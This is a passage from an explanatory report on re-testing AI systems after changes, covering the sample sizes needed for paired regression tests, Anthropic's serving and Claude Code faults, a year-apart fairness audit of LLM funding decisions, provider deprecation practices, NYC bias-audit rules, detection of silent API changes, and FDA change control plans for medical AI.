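Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, apply the test to models that engineers have modified to run faster. They give 10 per cent as a typical share of differing items, and calculate that an analyst who ignores the pairing in such a case would overestimate the uncertainty about 2.2 times. They also test only for losses, which is reasonable for a release gate and reduces the 860 items to about 680. A new model or a rewritten prompt may change more answers than a faster version of the same model does, and then the team needs more items:

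| Drop to detect | Different items for each version | Same items, results differ on 10% | Same items, results differ on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 65% | 1,370 | 310 | 620 |
| 70% to 67% | 3,760 | 860 | 1,740 |
| 70% to 69% | 33,300 | 7,840 | 15,690 |

Detecting a drop one third as large takes about nine times as many items. The misrouting of August 2025 would have been even harder to catch this way. If 0.8 per cent of requests had failed outright, a score of 70 per cent would have fallen by 0.56 points, and detecting that with independent samples would have taken about 106,000 items per sample.

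The formula assumes that the items are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that this assumption can fail badly when several questions concern the same passage of text. On one reading test, the correct margin of error was three times the margin calculated by assuming independence, so a team would need about nine times as many questions to compensate. Repeated comparisons also raise the number of items needed. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent across 40 prompt lines, a team could test each line at the 0.125 per cent level, but it would then need about 1,820 items instead of 860.

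Miller works at Anthropic and published this advice, which includes using paired comparisons and power calculations, nine months before the first serving fault. Neither postmortem says whether the teams followed it.

Many real test suites are too small to detect drops of this size. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's main benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. If two versions differed on 10 per cent of the questions, the full benchmark would detect a 3-point drop only about 58 per cent of the time, and a 100-question benchmark would detect it about 16 per cent of the time.

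A report of "no regressions found" therefore means little without the number of items tested. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for results that cannot distinguish a real change from noise, much as Zhao's auditor can return "undecidable". A release gate would then need a rule for inconclusive results, such as running more items or releasing the update to fewer people. *AgentAssay* also saves runs by checking results as they arrive and stopping once they are clear, which cut the number of trials by 78 per cent in experiments with three kinds of agent. This matters because, at the $5 to $15 per run that Bhardwaj assumes for the most capable models, testing the new version alone on 860 items would cost $4,300 to $12,900.

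The paired method only works if the developer keeps the result for every item. Averages can hide large changes on individual items. Reynolds cites a dataset in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. The typical model's average score changed by less than one point, but its scores on individual questions changed by nearly seven points on average, some up and some down.

### Anthropic's repairs and the limits of staged rollout

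After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions of its serving software, and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live systems and to build tools for investigating users' reports without weakening users' privacy. The live evaluations may be one reason it could rule out the serving software quickly in 2026. But Claude Code adds its own prompt, settings and memory management on top of the API, so a test that calls the API directly cannot detect faults in those additions.

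Anthropic's April 2026 repairs apply to that upper layer. The company promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the line-by-line ablations. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code. Any change that might make Claude less capable will go through more evaluations, a "soak" period in which staff watch for delayed problems, and a gradual rollout.

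In a gradual or staged rollout, the developer gives the update to a small share of users first and extends it to others only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from faults that the tests missed. Zhou recommends deciding in advance which results will stop the rollout, so that a team under pressure cannot explain away a bad one. Where the risk is high, Zhou suggests a shadow deployment before the rollout, in which the new system processes real requests but nobody acts on its answers.

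Staged rollouts are statistically weaker than paired tests, because the two versions serve different people with different tasks. The measurements are also cruder. Suppose 1 per cent of conversations normally get a thumbs-down, and a faulty update raises this to 1.1 per cent. To detect the change with the same power as before, the developer would need about 163,000 conversations with each version. A large service can collect that many, but perhaps not from a small first group. The developer must also assign users at random, since volunteers for early updates may have different habits from other users.

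The trial also has to last long enough. Claude Code's bug appeared only after a user left a session for over an hour and then continued it for several turns.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of cautious rollout for simpler prediction models that need retraining as their data change. In the system it describes, every retrained model passes through two trial stages, called canary stages, and is rolled back if it does worse than its predecessor. When retraining was penalized no more than a single wrong prediction, the system did better without the canary stages on 11 of 13 data streams, probably because the trials delayed good updates as well as bad ones. The measure counts every wrong prediction equally, so it gives no extra weight to a rare failure that does serious harm.

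### Choosing what to test again

No team can run every test after every small change. Zhou proposes a frozen regression suite, a compact set of important cases and past failures that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompts, the document search or the main documents change. Badagi and colleagues also run all prompt tests at least daily and investigate any score that falls by more than 5 per cent over a week. After an incident, they add the case to the tests and confirm that the tests catch it before releasing the fix.

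Anthropic's six changes are a useful check on these proposals. Only the length limit matches an event on Zhou's list. The others concerned routing, a server setting, the code for choosing tokens, a default setting and the handling of old sessions. A daily run would not depend on anyone recognising these as risky changes, but it would find a fault only if it included a suitable test:

| Change | A test that could have exposed it |
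|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Send separate conversations through the live service and check which type of server handled each |
| Corrupted output | Scan answers for characters from unexpected scripts |
| Faulty token selection | Compare the fast search with an exact one, on the same chips and across many batch sizes |
| Lower reasoning effort | Run the same tasks at both settings (Anthropic's tests did find a slight loss) |
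| Deleted reasoning | Leave a session idle for over an hour, continue for several turns, and check that the later reasoning is still there |
| Length limit | Run a broad set of coding tasks with and without the line |

Four of these tests each check a specific mechanism and don't need a large sample. But someone has to think of the mechanism first, which is much easier after the fault has occurred.

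Ordinary software teams trace which functions an edit could affect and rerun only those functions' tests. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) points out that this does not work for a retrained model, because nobody can read the change in behaviour from the source code. The effects of a new line in a system prompt are just as hard to trace, even though the line itself is readable.

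Researchers therefore select tests by behaviour. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) group a bug-fixing agent's test cases by how the old version handled them. After an update, they run a few cases from each group and compare the logs for signs of trouble, such as the agent jumping back and forth between steps. They then run the full tests, starting with the groups that showed the worst signs. This found the damaged groups sooner than a random order did, the only alternative they compared it with.

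She and Lin instead look for a small set of questions that predicts the full score. They sort the questions by difficulty and choose some from each level. With 200 of the 519 questions, the estimate was off by 1.4 points on average. That error is small enough to follow a trend, but it is almost half of the 3-point drop in the example above. She and Lin also did not measure how many regressions the smaller sets would miss. They recommend choosing the questions again after any material change to the agent, and occasionally running the full benchmark to check the estimate.

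Kübler and colleagues save effort by removing benchmark items whose results are unlikely to change between versions. This cut one large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the informative items. The method makes sense for the small numerical errors they study, but an unfamiliar fault may affect questions that every earlier version answered correctly. For example, a Thai word could appear in the answer to an easy question as well as a hard one. A team using a reduced suite could add a random sample of the removed items to each run, so that every item is eventually tested again.

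Reynolds would likewise reopen a claim based on tests only if an update changes the claim's object, conditions or assumptions. After the effort setting changed, for example, Anthropic could have kept its task definitions and scoring rules, but it needed new results for any claim about how well Claude Code performs by default. To work out which claims an update affects, a developer has to record the configuration behind each result, including settings that nobody thought of as part of the model. If a supplier does not reveal enough to determine what changed, Reynolds would narrow the claim or make it conditional rather than assume that the old evidence still applies.

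## A fairness audit repeated after one year

Many companies rent a language model from a provider instead of running their own. They request it by a model identifier, such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", and the provider decides which model responds and how. The provider can change either without telling anyone, which can make an audit of the company's product out of date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same fairness audit twice, a year apart, to find out how much of the first result still held.

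### The startup-funding task

Each model in the study played a venture capitalist. It read a short pitch for a language-learning app, decided whether to invest, and if so named an amount in euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder varied. Founders had one of 36 names, which signalled their gender and one of six origins (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma). They had studied at a famous university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or at a less famous one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). This gives

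36 names × 2 levels of university × 3 countries = 216 profiles

and each model judged every profile 25 times, or 5,400 calls in all. Since the rest of the prompt was identical, a consistent difference in funding between profiles must come from the founder's name, pronouns or university.

Facchini tested four models on 14 September 2025 and six on 14 September 2026. On 18 and 19 October 2026, six models judged the original pitch and five new ones, for businesses such as delivery routing and physiotherapy. The three waves took 248,400 calls over 13 months.

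The most consistent effect was a preference for founders from famous universities. Facchini does not call this preference unfair, because education is not a protected characteristic and investors may have economic reasons to value it. The study follows the preference because it is large enough to track over time.

By the second wave, three of the four models from the first wave were gone. Mistral had retired mistral-large-2411 on 31 May 2026, and Google had shut down gemini-2.0-flash a day later. Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek-V3.1 model Facchini used, had withdrawn it from that service on 14 May. None of the three had lasted nine months after the audit. Only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under its old name, and OpenAI has since scheduled its shutdown for January 2027.

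### Different results under the same name

For gpt-4.1, Facchini compared nine effects between the two years: those of a famous university, a female founder, five origins (each against White American) and two university countries (each against the United States). A joint test of all nine gave F(9, 35) = 3.29, p = 0.005. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would turn up about once in 200 audits. The true p-value may be somewhat higher, because such tests tend to exaggerate significance when the data come from only a few dozen names.

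It is much harder to tell which effects changed. The study measures each one as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation:

d = (mean for famous universities − mean for others) / standard deviation

In 2025, gpt-4.1 gave founders from famous universities €16,950 more on average (d = 0.47). A year later the gap was €12,966 (d = 0.37). This fall is significant if all 5,400 calls are treated as independent (p = 0.029 after correction for testing nine effects). But calls that share a name tend to produce similar results, and a finding about founders in general has to hold across names. When the 36 names are the unit of analysis, the fall is not significant even before correction (p = 0.084).

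The Holm correction multiplies the smallest of the nine p-values by nine, the next smallest by eight, and so on. The smallest, 0.015, was for French names, which had earned founders extra money in 2025 (d = 0.30) but not in 2026. The correction raises it to about 0.13, above the usual limit of 0.05, so no single change at the level of names remains significant. An auditor could report that the pattern had changed but could not say with confidence which part.

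With 36 names, the study could reliably detect a change in the university effect only if d moved by at least 0.18, nearly twice the change it found. A stronger audit would need more names, because more calls with the same names add little information.

When Facchini repeated the audit in October 2026, gpt-4.1's university effect was 0.38, almost the same as in September. This makes it less likely that the fall over the year was ordinary variation between runs, but one repeat is weak evidence, and the effects in two other models changed more over the same five weeks. The effect in Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and the change remained significant after the correction. The effect in OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol halved from 0.34 to 0.17, but this change was not significant across names. Its effect had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September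 run, so Facchini regards the model as unstable.

### What Facchini's own records could establish

Facchini could rule out a reworded prompt as the cause of gpt-4.1's change because the software had saved every prompt in 2025. The prompt files from the two years are byte-for-byte identical, and the study includes their hash.

The records of which models answered were weaker. In 2025 the software did not log the model name that the provider reported with each answer. Billing records from that month support the identity of three of the four models, but OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. The program that sent the requests is therefore the only evidence of which OpenAI model answered in 2025, and that model is the only one Facchini could test again under the same name.

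A fuller log might not have revealed the cause of the change either. Claude's reported name matched the requested one in both September and October 2026, but its results differed. Facchini distinguishes "version drift", in which the provider keeps the model but changes its infrastructure, safety filters or default settings, from "product drift", in which the provider replaces or removes the model. Auditors cannot tell which occurred from the outputs alone, so the cause of gpt-4.1's change is unknown.

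### How DeepSeek's bias moved

When a provider retires a model, customers usually switch to its successor. Facchini compared each of the four original models with its successor, and in all four pairs the joint test found a difference. The university effect changed most clearly at DeepSeek:

| | DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Founders from famous universities who received funding | 62.3% | 90.7% |
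| Other founders who received funding | 55.5% | 57.2% |
| Gap in the average amount, funded founders only | €30,435 | €9,403 |
| Gap in the average amount, counting unfunded founders as zero | €31,421 | €75,055 |

(The percentages follow from the study's overall funding rates and gaps, since half of the profiles had each kind of university.)

The old model funded founders from famous universities and other founders at similar rates, but gave larger amounts to those from famous universities. The new model gives similar amounts to funded founders in both groups, but funds a much larger share of those from famous universities. An auditor who kept measuring only the amounts among funded founders would conclude that the bias had fallen by two thirds, although the total gap had more than doubled.

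A standardised measure can also mislead. Between Mistral's old and new models, the gap in euros fell from €24,084 to €19,691, a difference that could be chance. The effect size, d, nevertheless rose from 0.23 to 0.51, as if the bias had doubled, because the new model's amounts varied much less, with a standard deviation of €39,000 instead of €106,000. An auditor who wants to compare results over the years should keep the raw amounts.

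Facchini measured the successors of the DeepSeek, Google and Mistral models a year after the originals, so these comparisons cannot separate the effect of a new model from anything else the provider changed in that time. Only the two OpenAI models ran on the same day. They differed overall, but the difference in their university effects was no longer statistically significant after the correction.

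### A lasting bias and expiring evidence

Facchini combines these findings in a theory called "evidence anchoring". According to the theory, how long an audit result stays useful depends on whether the audited property belongs to one model or to a whole class of similar models, and on who controls changes to the model. If the property belongs to the class and an outside provider controls the changes, a bias can persist even after the evidence for it is out of date.

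The preference for famous universities fits this description. It appeared in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across five developers. Across all six pitches, it was significant in 33 of the 36 model-pitch combinations, and the three exceptions all came from gpt-5.6-sol. Facchini thinks the models share the preference because they learned from similar data, which reflect how investors behaved in the past.

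One remedy that follows from the theory is to audit the whole class of models, so that the finding still applies after the model changes. A fund could learn from such an audit that its next model will probably favour the same founders. But the size of the effect ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 across the runs, so the fund would still have to test the new model to learn whether its bias was tolerable. The other remedy is to give the user more control through fixed model versions, binding notice of changes, and a record of which model produced each answer.

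The study supports the theory less strongly than these numbers suggest. Facchini acknowledges forming the main hypotheses in their current form after collecting the first two waves. The study also required an effect present in all the models, which is partly why Facchini chose this one, so its persistence is not very surprising. Someone who had instead followed the advantage of French names in gpt-4.1 might have concluded that biases disappear within a year. Facchini did predict the direction of the university effect before the third wave, but five of the six models in that wave had already shown it in September. All the evidence comes from one task, and nobody has checked how people perceive the 36 names.

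### What providers promise

Facchini examined 43 passages from the documentation, policies and contracts of the five developers and Together AI in October 2026 to find out how much warning customers get. One person classified the passages with help from a language model, and no second person checked the classification, but the study's data include the address of each passage.

| Company | Stated minimum notice before retiring a standard model | Notice given for a model in the study |
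|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (gpt-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (mistral-large-2411) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date on record (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| Google | None | 3.5 months (gemini-2.0-flash) |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice that their policies state. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. The notice periods appear in documentation that the companies can edit at any time. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same, and all allow the provider to change or discontinue the service.

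Customers at least find out when a model is retired, because requests to it eventually fail. On 8 October 2026, 24 days after Facchini had audited gemini-3.7-flash, Google began sending requests for that model to gemini-3.8-flash. Google announced the change in its changelog, but customers' software kept working, and nothing in the answers indicated that the model had changed. Facchini measured a d of 0.61 for the newer model, compared with 0.41 for the older one.

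Four of the companies offer fixed versions that are meant to stay the same. Anthropic makes the firmest promise, but that promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. In July 2026 Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model with the same weights but a new safety filter. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, and that this can alter a model's output. Neither company gives dates that would explain the changes Facchini measured. A customer who requests a fixed version therefore avoids a planned replacement, but the model's behaviour can still change.

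### New York City's one-year rule

New York City's Local Law 144 sets a fixed lifetime for a bias audit. Employers in the city may use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the main calculation for software that selects candidates:

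impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The city's law sets no such limit. According to NYC DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

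DeepSeek's figures show how much the ratio can change in a year. For founders from less famous universities, it was 55.5 / 62.3 = 0.89 with the old model and 57.2 / 90.7 = 0.63 with the new one. Local Law 144 doesn't cover this case, because it applies to sex, race and ethnicity in hiring, but a hiring product that switched to a new model with a similar change would go from above 0.8 to well below it. Whether last year's audit would still count depends on whether the product is still the same tool after the switch. Neither the rule's section on bias audits nor the department's answers mention updates, so an employer could argue that it is.

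The choice of measure matters as much as the time between audits. gpt-4.1 funded every founder in both years, so its ratio was a perfect 1.00 even though it gave some founders thousands of euros more than others. For software that scores candidates, the rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which would probably have detected the gap.

Auditing more often would only partly solve the problem. Google replaced its model after 24 days and Claude's results changed within five weeks, whereas gpt-4.1 was stable over the same period. Monthly audits would have come too late for some of Google's customers and wasted money for OpenAI's. Facchini recommends tying new audits to events such as a retirement notice or a redirect. Similarly, the 2026 proposal for frontier developers would let a certification lapse after a material change, meaning one large enough that the earlier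 conclusion needs review. This works for changes that providers announce. The findings may apply less to hiring software that uses simpler models, which its vendor may rarely update.

The audits published under the law do not show how often hiring tools change. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 of them from 44 reports published up to November 2024. The results for some tools differed between 2023 and 2024, but without version numbers the researchers could not tell whether the tools had changed or only the applicants. Some employers and auditors had erased the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

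A recently dated audit may still describe an old version of a system. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 reports that appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's reports. The city allows this because it sets no limit on the age of the data, though the published summary must explain where the data came from.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law ineffective. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including asking companies to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, more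 staff and a division for data analysis. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement, including on algorithmic decisions.

### How outsiders detect a silent change

Unannounced changes by providers are a problem for any rule based on events, so researchers have developed ways to detect them from outside. In March and June 2023, Lingjiao Chen and colleagues put the same kinds of maths, coding and sensitive questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As Facchini recounts, they found large differences between the two months, and OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated the models.

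Gao and colleagues (2024) treated the problem as a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same model. The test needs only the answers, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) calls it prohibitively expensive for continuous monitoring because it takes so many queries.

*You've Changed* (2025) compares simple features of the text, such as the number of words or the share of long words. It applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

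D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

If 40 per cent of the old answers and 65 per cent of the new ones are shorter than 100 words, D is at least 0.25. With 100 answers in each sample, a D above about 0.19 would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, so this difference would count as a change. The test can miss an update that changes a model's decisions but not its style. If a model replies only "invest" or "decline", for example, the test has very little to measure.

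Some providers also return the probability that the model assigned to each token, which can shift long before the chosen word changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an experiment that used these probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints (models as served by a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. Each query asked for a single token, which kept the cost low. The software compared each group of 24 results with the next and flagged large shifts. It found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the 189 endpoints.

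The researchers could not tell how many of the 37 suspected changes were real, because they had no record of actual changes to compare them with. When they asked some of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The researchers also suspected changes to models with public weights, so customers who choose an open model but let someone else run it have the same problem.

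Many providers do not reveal probabilities, and for these a method called B3IT, from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come next. If g is the difference between the model's scores for the two tokens and T is the temperature, the chance of the first one is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

When the scores are equal, P is 50 per cent. Suppose an update changes g by only 0.01. At a temperature of 1, P rises to 50.25 per cent, and detecting the change would take about 628,000 answers from each version, by the previous section's formula for independent samples. At a temperature of 0.01, P rises to 73 per cent, and about 66 answers are enough. On the TinyChange benchmark, B3IT performed about as well as methods that use probabilities, at one thirtieth of the cost of the next-best method that uses only the answers.

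These sensitive prompts differ between models, so the monitor may have to search for new ones after a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by sending a fixed set of prompts to every model, so a company can keep comparing results through any number of changes.

The fingerprint method also deals with the false alarms that come from checking often. A team that ran an ordinary test every day at the 5 per cent level would get about 18 false alarms a year from a model that never changed. The fingerprint method instead uses e-values, which measure evidence of a change and average at most 1 as long as nothing has changed. In the usual version, the team multiplies each day's e-value into a running product. If the model stays the same, the chance that this product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the team can check every day and stop whenever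 it likes. However, it may have to wait longer for an alarm than with a single test planned in advance.

An alarm from any of these methods means that the outputs have changed, but the change may not affect fairness. A harmless change to the serving software could trigger an alarm, particularly with a method as sensitive as B3IT. The methods could also miss a change that does affect fairness, since general prompts may not reveal a new filter that affects only questions about hiring or investment. A company could reduce that risk by including some prompts from its own audit in the daily check, such as the same pitch from a Harvard and a Utah graduate, and repeating the full audit when the results for those prompts differ from those in the last audit.

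## Medical devices: approving planned updates in advance

New York's law requires a new audit after a year even if the hiring software hasn't changed, whereas US law on medical devices requires a new review when the product changes. A company needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell most devices that carry more than a low risk, including software that reads scans or raises alarms. If the company later wants to make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again and wait for the FDA's decision.

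This works for a hip implant, which may stay the same for years. But machine-learning software improves when its maker retrains it, and a company that retrained its software every three months could need four reviews a year. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices on the market as "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time.

FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make those changes without another application.

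### The law and the current guidance

In 2019, FDA proposed approving planned device updates in advance. The first plans for such updates appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress did not provide a specific legal basis until December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a manufacturer needs no new application for a change consistent with an authorised plan, as long as the device keeps its intended use. FDA may also set performance requirements for such changes.

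The guidance now in force is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The previous version (FDA, 2024) describes the same three-part plan and explains each part in detail.

The guidance is only a recommendation, but a manufacturer with an authorised plan must follow that plan, though it need not make the planned changes. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally counts as "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

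An international forum of device regulators finalised principles for adopting such plans in August 2026, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for changes planned in advance.

### The three parts of a plan

The plan begins with a description of modifications. FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A change might improve accuracy by retraining on more data of the same type, make the software compatible with another brand of scanner, or adapt it to a group of patients within the approved population. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update, whether software or a person will make each change, and whether all devices will receive the same version. If hospitals can receive different versions, an auditor will need a record of which version each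 hospital had.

The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four components:

| Component | What the manufacturer decides in advance | A question FDA suggests considering |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How to collect, label and store new data, and how to keep test data away from developers | How many sites will supply data, and where are they? |
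| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change | Will retraining start on a date, after a certain amount of new data, or when the data drift? |
| Performance evaluation | The measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria | Could a gain on one measure come with an unacceptable loss on another? |
| Update procedure | How to install the update, inform users and monitor the results | Is there a plan for returning devices to an earlier version? |

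Acceptance criteria are the results that a changed device must achieve before release. They work like the release gates at AI companies, except that the manufacturer cannot lower a threshold after a disappointing result, because changing the plan generally requires another FDA review. If a retrained model misses a criterion, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the model. The manufacturer may repeat the test if an investigation finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

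FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original device. Suppose a plan allowed a loss of up to 2 percentage points in accuracy, measured only against the previous version. Five updates that each lost 1.5 points would all pass, and the device would end up 7.5 points worse than the one FDA reviewed. If each update were also compared with the original, the second would fail, because the total loss would have reached 3 points. To make this comparison, the manufacturer has to keep a working copy of the original.

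The last part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. Under a similar requirement, OpenAI would have had to consider, before releasing its April 2025 update, how the separate changes in it might combine.

### A planned retraining and an unplanned claim

In one of FDA's examples, a hypothetical intensive-care monitor uses an AI model to analyse signals such as heart activity and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The plan has two acceptance criteria: the false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity (the share of real episodes that trigger the alarm) must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

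FDA uses letters in place of numbers, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points, and the manufacturer runs both versions on recordings of 1,000 real episodes. The original detects 900 and the retrained model 896. They disagree on 60 episodes, of which the original alone detects 32 and the new model alone 28. The measured loss is 0.4 points, but the true loss could be larger. The upper end of the usual 95 per cent confidence interval is

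0.004 + 1.96 × √((0.06 − 0.004²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 points, which is within the margin. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can release the update. It changes the device's labelling, informs users and documents the change in its own quality system, but does not need to apply to FDA.

With only 250 episodes and the same proportions, the upper end would be 3.4 points and the update would fail. Because the manufacturer must show that any loss is small, a small test set makes even a good update more likely to fail, which gives the manufacturer a reason to collect enough data. An ordinary regression test fails an update only when there is evidence of a loss, so a small test set makes a bad update more likely to pass.

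In FDA's second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model and finds the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before. However, the new model can also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The manufacturer needs to submit a new application, because the plan did not include prediction or any method for testing it. Predictions need different tests from alarms about current instability, such as measuring how early the warning comes and how often the predicted episode never happens.

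A planned change can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer carries it out. In another of FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as the plan allows, but has to use a different method for deciding the correct answers (the reference standard) than the plan specified. The company therefore needs a new application too.

### Few devices have a plan

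Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4 per cent) had such a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of data up to April 2026, found plans for 34 of 870 devices, or about 4 per cent, although FDA had authorised many of the others before section 515C existed. FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025. Most of the planned changes concerned retraining, compatibility with more equipment, or optimising the algorithm.

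Dabek and colleagues think the low use may be a missed opportunity. Manufacturers with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, so the researchers suspect there are unidentified barriers. One barrier may be that a company has to design tests for future versions before it knows what those versions will need. If it expects only one large update, an ordinary application may be simpler. The number of plans doesn't show how many updates manufacturers have released under them.

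### Vague plans and incomplete public summaries

A plan is only useful if it is specific, because a plan to "improve accuracy using new data" would allow almost any retraining. FDA recommends linking every change to a particular test, and provides a sample table for doing so. It can ask a manufacturer to revise a vague plan during the review. If the problems remain, it may authorise the device without the plan.

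Outsiders have less to go on. Dabek and colleagues checked whether the public record for each device included four elements:

| Element | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |

The radiology review scored the documentation on an eight-point scale based on FDA's guidance. Scores ranged from 0 to 8, with a mean of 5. For nine of the 34 devices, FDA's public database did not match the device's summary, and the researchers had to resolve the difference by hand.

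A plan may include a threshold even if its public summary doesn't. FDA reads the full plan, but the public version may omit trade secrets. A hospital needs the threshold to know how much sensitivity the device might lose in an update. Publishing "no more than 3 points below the original" would reveal little about how the model works, so trade secrecy seems a weak reason for leaving it out. The radiology review recommends making standardised public reporting a condition of authorisation.

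Another concern is that updates may not be checked independently. FDA reviews the plan in advance, but the manufacturer runs the tests and decides whether its own update has passed. If the manufacturer later applies for a different change, it summarises the updates it has made under the plan, and FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again. An update under a plan therefore depends on the manufacturer's quality assurance unless an inspector examines the records.

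Manufacturers should at least have those records, because the quality rules in force when FDA wrote the 2024 guidance required them to keep records for the device's expected life, and for no less than two years after release. FDA has since adopted an international standard that it considers substantially similar.

### Drift and unfamiliar patients

A device can also perform worse without an update, for instance when a hospital buys new scanners or begins treating older patients. FDA officials wrote in a 2024 journal article, quoted in a presentation by FDA's Jessica Paulsen, that AI performance should be monitored where the device is used. FDA's guidance asks manufacturers to describe how they monitor devices after release, but the radiology review found no mention in the public summaries of continuous monitoring or of how much drift would trigger retraining.

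The industry association AdvaMed replies that manufacturers must already report adverse events and follow quality rules after release, requirements that its *AI Policy Roadmap* (2025) describes as substantial. These requirements work best when someone notices that a device has caused harm. If the intensive-care monitor began to detect 85 of every 100 episodes instead of 90, staff would treat five more patients late and might never suspect the software. In its list of questions for manufacturers, FDA asks how they will track diagnostic errors that do not count as adverse events.

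Monitoring every device closely would be expensive. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) proposes focusing monitoring on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could cause meaningful harm, and relying on existing safety processes for the rest.

Drift is not the only reason a device may do worse in a hospital than in its tests. FDA recommends test data that represent the intended patients and generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data. Even so, a particular hospital may differ from all of them. Suppose the monitor detects 90 per cent of unstable hours and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of stable ones. The same device would perform very differently in these two units:

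| Per 1,000 patient-hours | Busy unit | Quiet unit |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable hours | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 45 | about 50 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 15% |

Staff in the quiet unit might learn to ignore the alarm, even though the device meets the same acceptance criteria in both places. A plan can allow the manufacturer to adapt the model to each hospital, but then each version needs its own test data. A quiet unit with ten unstable hours in every thousand would take a long time to record enough episodes.

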